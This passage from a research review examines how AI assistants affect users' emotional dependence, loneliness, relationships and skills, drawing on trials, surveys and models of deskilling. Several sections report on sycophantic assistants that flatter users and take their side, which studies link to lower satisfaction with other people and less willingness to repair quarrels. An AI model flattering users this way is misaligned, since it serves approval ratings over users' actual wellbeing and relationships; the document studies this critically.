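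Even these estimates don't isolate the effects of the assigned conditions, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, which the conditions themselves changed. People who typed averaged 4.4 minutes a day, and those with the expressive voice averaged 6.2. If an expressive voice keeps people talking longer, and that makes them more dependent, adjusting for time would remove part of the harm and make the voice look safer than it is.

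In the month-long trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were more emotionally dependent on it at the end and reported more compulsive use and loneliness. This is only a correlation, because nobody was assigned to long sessions. People who had used companion apps before the study were also more dependent at the end. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

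The second study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined ordinary use. It used automated classifiers to find emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection, in more than three million conversations, and looked closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most cues, most of these users showed the cue rarely or almost never. The cues appeared regularly in the top tenth of users, and in more than half of all conversations for a few people. An average across all users could therefore hide a large effect on a small group.

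Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users over time. Emotional cues mostly stayed level or became less frequent, but in a small group they increased. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or events in those people's lives caused the increase.

The results on voice show that ordinary usage data can be misleading. On the platform, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where people couldn't choose between voice and text, voice produced no clear increase in these cues. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak.

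The British trial and the ChatGPT trial seem to disagree about personal conversations. Emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points out of 100 compared with policy debates in the British trial, while personal topics slightly lowered dependence compared with a free choice of topic in the ChatGPT trial. The trials used different comparison groups and also asked different questions. Kirk and colleagues asked whether people had used the AI's advice and wished they could discuss problems with it between sessions. Someone who has discussed her problems with it for a month is likely to say yes, and that could be entirely healthy. Fang and colleagues asked about distress at separation and a felt need for the chatbot, which are closer to dependence.

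### The dispute over addiction

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, argue that some people are already addicted to chatbots. They describe three types of addiction: escaping into role-play, becoming absorbed in a simulated companion, and being unable to stop pursuing questions. UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports that the research drew on 334 Reddit posts and looked for six components of addiction. Such posts can show what kinds of trouble people have, but not how common it is.

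Treuer and Incze (2026), two clinical researchers in Budapest, propose in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* treating chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could contribute to psychotic symptoms in vulnerable people. Their article is a viewpoint based on early clinical observations.

A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, described by Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reaches a much more sceptical conclusion. The reviewers examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They accept that people form bonds that matter to them, but conclude that the studies don't establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They describe involvement as a wide spectrum. Some people may still be addicted to chatbots, but the evidence doesn't support calling chatbot addiction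 an established condition.

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) sets a strict standard for attachment. The relationship must outlast its novelty, which takes at least a few weeks. The person must seek contact voluntarily, and researchers can't infer this from her continued use of a device that she needs for something else. She must say that the relationship matters to her, and she must be distressed by an actual interruption, not just an imagined one. The British trial falls short on some of these criteria. Four weeks is close to the minimum, the researchers paid people to keep talking, and participants gave their sadness ratings before they had spent any time without the AI.

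*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that people's use of AI companions shows all four classic signs of attachment and that these products provoke unusually strong attachment. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes a study in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI than to anyone except a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. The two sides may be partly right about different people, since Replika users have chosen a product designed for intimacy.

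The disagreement matters in practice because calling heavy use an addiction implies that the user has lost some control and that the rest of her life is suffering, which would justify much stronger intervention than fondness for a chatbot would. Kirk and colleagues note two differences from familiar addictions. A higher dose usually makes an addiction worse, but the highest dose in their study put people off. Severe addiction also involves continuing despite damage, and they did not detect such damage.

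Gradual harm doesn't require addiction or even attachment, since someone can keep using a product she feels nothing for after it has stopped doing her any good. The British results suggest this kind of harm but don't establish it. People's enjoyment of the warm versions fell and their separation distress rose, but they still found those versions about as helpful as before. The emotional conversations provide better evidence of falling benefit, because their helpfulness ratings declined over the month while reliance grew relative to the policy group.

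### Grief after an update

The trials ended on a date that everyone knew in advance. But companies sometimes change a model that people have used for months or years, which lets researchers see what happens when a bond is interrupted. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined two such changes.

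In February 2023, Replika's owner abruptly removed erotic role-play after an Italian regulator raised concerns about minors. Some adult subscribers took this as rejection by a partner. In August 2025, after announcing the change in advance, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT‑5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than GPT‑4o.

The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each change. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Sadness and anger about loss also increased. People wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become somebody else. About 20% of the Replika posts expressing this kind of loss, and about 15% of the ChatGPT ones, also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

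This is good evidence that some people are distressed when a company changes a model they care about, and that this can happen with general-purpose assistants too. It meets a criterion that most questionnaires can't, because the interruption was real and the users hadn't joined an experiment.

However, the percentages describe posts, not users, and an unpopular update can change who posts. An upset user may write ten times while someone with no strong feelings stays silent. Some of the anger may also have been ordinary customer complaints about losing a feature. De Freitas notes that the study relied on linguistic markers rather than clinical assessments, and that people on these forums are probably heavier users than most. The researchers also could not tell how much of the distress came from the design of the apps and how much from the users' own circumstances, such as having few friends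 offline.

Grief is also weak evidence that a relationship was harmful. People grieve for friends and dogs, usually because the relationship was good. De Freitas doesn't think attachment to an AI is a problem in itself and says it can make people more resilient. On that view, the danger is that a company can hurt attached users by changing its product, even if the conversations had only helped them.

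*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, proposes a way to distinguish an understandable response to loss from something more worrying. Researchers would look for people who remain unable to adapt after losing a particular AI relationship, with lasting distress or disruption to daily life that a general dependence on AI wouldn't explain. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis. Testing it would mean following the same people for months after an update, because after 30 days researchers couldn't tell who would recover in the sixth week and who never would.

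When OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic, it was correcting a fault that training on user approval had helped to produce, but many users experienced the correction as a loss. A company that judged the update by users' reactions in the first month would have had a strong reason to reverse it, even if those users would have been better off with it several months later.

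## Effects on relationships with other people

By the third month, Ruth no longer talks about her partner with her sister or her friend at work. She could have grown attached to the assistant and still had those conversations, so losing them is a separate harm. It can happen in two ways.

*Displacement* is when time, or a request for help, goes to an AI system instead of a person. Ruth, for example, asks the assistant about the messages and so doesn't ring her sister. Displacement can happen with practical questions as well as emotional ones. Someone who asks a chatbot how long to roast a chicken may skip a call to his mother, in which they would have talked about other things too.

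*Comparison* with an AI assistant affects the relationships people keep. After ninety evenings with an assistant that always takes her side, Ruth may feel that her sister takes too long to understand her and argues too much, even though her sister hasn't changed.

If AI use displaces contact with other people, they should spend less time together. If people instead compare others unfavourably with a flattering assistant, they may spend as much time together as before but enjoy it less. A less flattering assistant should weaken the comparison, but it would still answer questions that people might otherwise have asked each other. AI use could also improve people's social lives, by freeing time for friends or by helping someone calm down before a difficult conversation.

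### Two weeks without AI

Most experiments in this area give people a chatbot to talk to, but *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took AI away from people who already used it. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which also showed any use on a phone.

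Few of these people used ChatGPT mainly for companionship. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

The table gives the difference between the fourteen-day and one-day groups in standard deviations, after allowing for where each group started:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
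| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (not statistically significant) |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 |

In daily reports, the fourteen-day group also had contact with more people, and the gap widened over the fortnight. Time spent working didn't change detectably, so people weren't simply socialising instead of working.

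An effect of 0.10 is half the size conventionally considered small. It would be too small to notice in one person, but it could matter across the hundreds of millions who use ChatGPT. When the researchers asked the fourteen-day group how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement and 42.3% described little or no change. Only 7.7% mentioned asking people for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 9.2% mentioned free time or fewer distractions. Asking AI for help instead of other people is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

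Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the size of the drop didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT. The effect may build up as AI becomes part of someone's routine, or early and late adopters may differ in some unmeasured way.

Participants reported all the social outcomes themselves, and they knew whether they were giving up AI for a day or a fortnight. Someone who expects a break from technology to help may make more effort to see friends, or may describe an ordinary fortnight more favourably. Mood and general well-being didn't improve, which is some evidence that participants weren't describing everything more favourably, but they could have expected the break to affect loneliness specifically.

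The groups also differed in pay and dropout rates. People who complied received $80 in the fourteen-day group and $5.71 in the one-day group. In the fourteen-day group 86% finished, compared with 74% in the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for the dropouts, although no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers. About a fifth of those who finished in the fourteen-day group had used AI when they shouldn't have, which probably made the measured effect smaller. OpenAI helped pay participants but had no role in the design or analysis.

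Even a flawless version of this experiment would measure the effect of stopping, which isn't necessarily the reverse of the effect of starting. Someone who has organised her work around ChatGPT and suddenly loses it may have to ask a colleague for help, while someone who never used it may have her own ways of managing alone. A two-week ban also gives people something to talk about. Every participant was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample left out those who value it most.

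It is also unclear why the difference persisted. The fourteen-day group said they were still using AI less two weeks later, but the usage records some of them shared showed no significant difference from the other group. Perhaps they had revived friendships that lasted after they could use AI again.

The experiment compared using an assistant with not using one, and did not compare models trained in different ways. If the effect is real, much of it may come from assistants being useful rather than sycophantic. A user who gets a good answer from an assistant may miss a conversation with another person, a loss that neither she nor the developer was tracking.

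### Beside an AI that always understands

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people that compared versions of GPT-4o given different instructions. A sycophantic version supported the user's view, while a neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides.

The first three studies were short. In the first, 228 people rated what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. They wanted emotional support and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77 and 0.64), but wanted information about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two versions of the AI, and those who used the sycophantic one reported more emotional support and validation. In the third, 592 people did the same and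 then imagined raising the problem with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected it to take more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

That last result suggests that the two routes are linked. Ruth has less reason to ring her sister if she feels the subject is settled after discussing it with the assistant, and even less if she also expects the call to be hard work.

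The fourth study followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Some had twelve conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of an AI, and the rest had none. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 with the neutral one (d = 0.20). They spent about as much time with other people, which would be expected if other people compared badly with the AI, but not if the AI displaced time with them.

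Users of the sycophantic and neutral versions didn't differ significantly in how well they felt other people understood them, but the gap between the AI and those people was narrower with the sycophantic version. Users of the neutral version felt 0.56 points less understood by the AI than by the people in their lives, compared with 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic version. A statistical analysis linked about 41% of the drop in satisfaction to this narrower gap. But the study randomised the AI's style and not the gap, so something else could have affected both the gap and satisfaction.

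The researchers had planned to examine social satisfaction, but as an exploratory measure rather than one of their main tests. Only one of the four main outcomes changed detectably. People became more inclined to take personal problems to the AI, relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They showed no detectable loss of intellectual humility. The published comparison on satisfaction is with a neutral AI, so it isolates the effect of affirmation but can't show whether either group would have been happier with their friends if they had used no AI.

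In the British trial of warm and cold models, participants felt less understood by the AI as the month went on. In this study, that feeling grew slightly over three weeks with both the sycophantic and neutral versions, even though neither remembered earlier conversations. Support on a personal dilemma may lose its effect more slowly than jokes and friendliness do, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

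In the fifth study, 500 people tried the three versions without labels and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. An assistant trained on these choices would have learned the style that left users less satisfied with other people. However, nearly half chose another style, and each trial conversation lasted only three turns.

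### Agreement in the middle of a quarrel

When an AI system sides with a user, it is often siding against someone who isn't in the conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., *Science*, 2026) found that people who got sycophantic responses were less willing to take steps to repair a conflict than people who got non-sycophantic ones. The people who got sycophantic responses also thought the answers were better, trusted the AI more and said they were more likely to use it again. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often and gave less attention to that person's point of view.

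This is a particularly clear case of ratings and return visits rewarding the wrong thing. However, the measures of willingness covered only what people intended to do, and some people who say they won't apologise later do.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more than people who had talked to a neutral one, and they were just as good at taking the other side's perspective. This doesn't necessarily contradict the effect described above, because someone can lose interest in repairing a quarrel without thinking any worse of the other person. Ruth might feel no angrier with her partner but be less inclined to bring up their quarrel, because the assistant has already told her that everything is fine.

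### Following people for a year

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 US users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. Heavier users reported higher well-being overall, but people who used the app for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or confided in it a lot.

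Neither result establishes a cause, since unhappy people may be the ones who look for companionship and have the most to confide. People with few close friends were somewhat more likely to use the app for companionship. If AI companions made up for missing friends, their use should look less harmful among these people, but the researchers found no sign of this.

Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers see which change comes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, did this with more than 2,000 adults from four Western countries. Participants answered surveys four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable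 measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection.

Folk and Dunn take this as early evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use, which in turn adds to loneliness. They urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. The evidence that chatbot use adds to loneliness comes from one survey question, and the better measure did not support it. A change in someone's life, such as a divorce, could also increase both loneliness and chatbot use, and repeated surveys can't rule that out.

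*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed up the same group's earlier Character.AI sample after about a year. Of the original 1,182 people, 439 responded again, and the rest were missing mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Respondents who were still heavily engaged with chatbots reported less in-person contact and lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as chatbot use displacing time with people. But they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as chatbot use and well-being, so the drop in contact may have come first. The estimated link is also weak. Someone one standard deviation higher in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, which corresponded to a difference in well-being of about 0.02.

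### Experiments that found relief

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026) presents the strongest case that companions help. In one experiment, a conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People also underestimated how much it would help. In another experiment, an AI companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week.

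To find out why, the researchers tested different versions of the chatbot. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a useless bot had no effect, a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect, and a friendly, empathetic one had the largest. Feeling heard seemed to matter most. Ibrahim and colleagues linked a similar feeling to lower satisfaction with other people, so the same quality in an assistant may relieve loneliness in the short term and make friends seem less satisfying later.

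These results are causal, unlike those from the surveys, but they cover only a short period. People rated their loneliness before and after talking to the companion, and the longest experiment lasted seven days.

Three experiments randomly assigned some participants to use a chatbot over two to four weeks. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) studied French adults. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 participants. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which Li and colleagues assigned university students to text on the app Discord.

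| Study | Assigned chatbot use | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | At least one personal conversation a day for 28 days | Life as usual | Loneliness rose |
| Guingrich and Graziano | A companion for 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Word games | No significant overall effect on social health or relationships |
| Li and colleagues | Texting a supportive chatbot for two weeks | Texting another student, or a one-sentence journal | Only those who texted a student became less lonely |

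The French experiment is by far the largest, with 12,365 participants according to the Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Compared with people who carried on as usual, those assigned to AI conversations also reported lower life satisfaction, more depressive feelings and more dinners eaten alone. They still rated the conversations as pleasant, so a company that collected only those ratings would have considered the product a success.

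The study's size also means that even a small effect could produce a clear result. Its analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), estimates that even 8,000 people would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. The plan also set out rival explanations in advance. AI might substitute for people, or daily talk about personal matters might encourage *rumination*, dwelling on problems without resolving them. The extra solitary dinners suggest substitution, and the depressive feelings would fit either explanation. The comparison group didn't have to reflect on their lives every day, so some of the effect might have come from daily reflection, which keeping a diary would also involve. Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own compliance.

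Li's trial did include a journal, and there the chatbot didn't make students measurably lonelier. It expressed more empathy than the human partners and eased negative mood, but it didn't reduce loneliness. Li suggests that people also benefit from supporting someone else, which they can't do with a chatbot. Students with human partners were the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended, so in this case the students' revealed preference was for the option that had helped most.

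The null result from Guingrich and Graziano is evidence mainly against large effects, because a simple comparison between two groups of about 90 people will miss an effect smaller than roughly 0.3 standard deviations more often than not. The ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of its assigned voices and topics on loneliness or time spent with people, but it had no group without a chatbot.

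### Relief each evening and more loneliness each month

Short-term relief and long-term loneliness are compatible if each conversation does two things. Suppose Ruth's loneliness stands at 50 out of 100 on the first evening. Talking to the assistant lowers it by 8 points until she goes to sleep. It also replaces a little contact with her sister and friend, so she starts the next evening 0.2 points lonelier. The numbers are invented:

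| Evening | Before the conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 42 |
| 31 | 56 | 48 |
| 41 | 58 | 50 |
| 91 | 68 | 60 |

The assistant helps Ruth on each of these evenings, and she is right to say so. Researchers who measured her loneliness before and after a conversation would find the same 8-point benefit in the third month as on the first day. They would find that she was getting lonelier if they compared her with a similar person who had no assistant. By the forty-first evening, she is as lonely after talking to it as she was before she first used it. Skipping an evening still makes her feel worse than using it would, so stopping looks like a mistake at first.

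Zhang describes AI companionship as a "social snack" in a Stanford University article (2026) that gives a similar account of short relief and slow isolation. The slow harm in the example is an assumption, though. It might level off after a few weeks, and someone whose conversations with the assistant don't replace anything might get the relief without any harm.

The effect therefore depends heavily on what a person would otherwise do. De Freitas and colleagues found that a companion was better than YouTube, which may be the realistic alternative for someone who lives alone and has nobody to ring. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Ruth, however, would otherwise have talked to her sister. The same conversation could help someone with nobody to ring and leave Ruth worse off, and the average effect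 across both might be close to zero.

People's own impressions are unlikely to settle whether chatbots harm their relationships. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) reports a poll of 496 US adults in which 10% said chatbots had made their loneliness better, 5% said worse and 45% reported no change. Respondents can notice that a conversation cheered them up, but they can't easily notice that a friend would have rung if they had kept in touch.

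Random assignment keeps lonely people's choice to use chatbots from skewing the results, but its value also depends on when researchers question participants and what they compare. Asking before the day's conversation avoids mistaking temporary relief for a lasting change. Comparing the AI with a human or a journal shows whether the AI matters or just the daily routine. None of these experiments compared models trained on user approval with models that weren't, although Ibrahim and colleagues came close by instructing a model to be sycophantic. Apart from follow-ups, the randomised experiments also ended within about a month, and the studies that lasted a year weren't randomised.

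These studies all measured the people who used the AI. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns from friends or family to an AI companion, the friends or family also lose company and support. Ruth's sister has received fewer calls for three months, but nobody asked her to rate the assistant because she never used it.

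## Loss of skill and persistence

Ruth's nightly conversations replace conversations with other people. The nursing student mentioned earlier, who has an AI do every dosage calculation, is giving up the practice she would get from doing them herself. Her assistant doesn't flatter her or try to keep her talking. It gives her the right dose in two seconds, and she rates the answer highly, which is fair because it is exactly what she asked for.

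To work out the dose herself, she would have to pick the relevant numbers out of the prescription and set up the proportion. She would probably get the units wrong a few times and have to find out why. People learn the calculation by doing these things, and a complete answer makes them unnecessary. *Cognitive offloading* is psychologists' term for using an outside aid, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to reduce the mental demands of a task. It is often sensible, since people rarely need to memorise things like shopping lists.

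The student may never learn to calculate doses. A nurse with ten years' experience may get worse at it through disuse. Either may also give up sooner on a hard calculation when no AI is available, even if she could have solved it. Researchers need different evidence for each. An exam can show that one group of students learned less than another, but to show that an expert has lost a skill, researchers have to compare her performance with her own earlier performance. In either case, a low score may only mean that someone stopped trying.

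### Practice that never happens

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes the best-known experiment on learning, which involved nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had a chatbot built on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor version with the teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but not the answer.

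| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores and made no detectable difference to exam scores. The tutor version's hints therefore largely prevented the harm, but students' greater success in practice didn't lead to measurably more learning.

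The chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so students might have done badly because it taught them mistakes. Bastani and colleagues checked this by comparing problems the chatbot often got wrong with problems it usually got right, and concluded that students did badly mainly because they used it as a crutch. If that is correct, a more accurate model wouldn't fix the problem. Students with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor version thought they had done much better in the exam than they had. A developer who asked students at the end of the session how much they had learned would have been misled about both products.

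The exam immediately followed the practice, so it can't show whether the gap lasted. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, cite an experiment by André Barcaui in which students who had studied with ChatGPT remembered significantly less 45 days later than other students. They also cite an experiment on programmers by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in which participants who delegated their coding tasks to the AI learned the least. Those who stayed mentally engaged learned more, but still less than the group without AI. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) interprets the same experiment slightly more hopefully, as showing that some ways of using the AI preserved learning. The sample was small, and people who choose to delegate may differ from people who don't.

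AI help can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those who received maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, against 1.85% for those who had no help. The harm to learning comes from taking a chatbot's answer and skipping the explanation, rather than from the explanation itself.

To find out how often that happens outside experiments, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths platform owned by McGraw Hill, where most of the researchers work. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by moving things around on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems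 fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. This did not happen among ten-year-olds or in supervised tests.

On supervised test questions that ALEKS had assigned at random, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 70% of students would once have got a question right, about 64% now do. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. A change in the curriculum or the student body probably wouldn't make the same kind of question harder under supervision and easier without it. But the supervised result is based on only 6,698 answers, and the true fall could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The records also don't show who used AI. FutureEd, an education think tank, cautions that the study doesn't establish how much students use AI or how much AI harms their learning.

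### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether AI help also makes people less willing to try. Across three experiments, they recruited 1,222 US adults online. Some worked on problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar. The model already had the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". Then the researchers took the AI away and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

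| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect, for a reason that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying from the AI. Liu and colleagues kept 97% of the AI group and only 74% of the control group, so the AI group retained more weak participants.

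In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared and used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked examples and later removed it, in case losing part of the screen was distracting. The difference in solving shrank from 17 points to 6 (d = −0.20), but it was still statistically significant and was about the same among people who had solved all three easy problems. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. Effects on both measures were larger in the reading experiment, but it had only 168 people after exclusions.

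Skipped problems counted as wrong. In all three experiments the gap in skipping was about half the gap in solving, so much of the apparent loss of ability could be due to participants making less effort. They were adults who had learned fractions years before, and they probably didn't forget how to do them within 15 minutes.

In the second experiment, the harm was mainly among the 61% of participants with AI access who said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 0.65 of the final problems, compared with 0.77 in the control group. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 0.76. This suggests that asking for answers causes the harm, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison isn't randomised. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the AI at all, solved 0.89, although the control group had no help either. They must have been more able or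 more motivated to begin with, and the easy pretest didn't detect this. It could also have missed a difference between people who ask for answers and people who ask for hints.

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the loss of persistence. People who have watched an AI finish problems in seconds may come to feel that a normal problem takes too long. They also miss the experience of getting stuck and then succeeding, which is how people find out what they can do. Neither explanation has been tested. If the first is right, the effect would grow with use, since each request would make unaided work feel more tiresome and the next request more attractive. The effect might also wear off within hours. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody tested the participants again later.

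### Skills that experts already have

The most direct evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth.

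Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that they counted only examinations carried out without the AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before to 22.4% in the three months after, a large drop in a measure that matters to patients. However, the study was observational and the doctors examined different patients in the two periods, so the season, the mix of cases or some other trend could account for part of the change.

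Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such drop in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, and their rate after its removal did not differ significantly from their starting rate.

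The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. The Polish result would then reflect a change in how doctors look at the screen more than a loss of knowledge. But the AI made no detectable difference to experienced Norwegian doctors even while they were using it, so perhaps they had never relied on it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors were still learning during the roughly two-year study, which could have hidden a loss. Even a temporary effect could harm patients who are examined without AI in a hospital that uses it for most examinations.

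Starting with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, although the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. However, Caosun and Aral cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual decline in expert judgement, which the researchers called "intuition rust". The evidence that experts lose skills is thinner and more mixed than the evidence that students fail to acquire them.

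### Gains every day and a loss over ten years

If AI use does erode skill, why would a sensible person keep using it? Caosun and Aral answer with a mathematical model. A worker has skill $S$, which is also what she produces without AI, and hands over a share $u$ of her work. Her output is

$$p(S,u) = (1-u)S + (\alpha + \beta S - \gamma u)\,u$$

The first term is her own work. In the second, $\alpha$ is what the AI contributes whoever is using it, and $\beta$ is how much its contribution depends on her skill. The $\gamma$ term lowers the return as she hands over more, because she delegates the easiest tasks first. Her skill changes over time according to

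$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \kappa\big[\bar S(1-u) - S\big]$$

where $\bar S$ is her full potential and $\kappa$ is how fast she learns and forgets. If she always hands over half her work, her skill drifts down to half her potential.

A programmer starts at full skill, with $\bar S = \alpha = \beta = \gamma = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.3$ a year, so her output simplifies to $S + u - u^2$. Each morning she chooses the $u$ that maximises that day's output. She always chooses one half, which adds 0.25 to her output however skilled she is.

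| Year | Skill (output that day without AI) | Output that day with AI | Running total compared with never using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.12 | +0.18 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.24 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.86 | +0.04 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.77 | −0.92 |

On every day in the table, she does better with the AI than she would without it. Yet after 2.3 years she produces less than she did before she started using it, and a few months into the sixth year her losses have cancelled out the early gains. By the tenth year she is about eleven months' work behind. If she stopped using the AI then, her output would immediately fall by a third, and she would need another 2.3 years of unaided practice to recover half of the lost skill.

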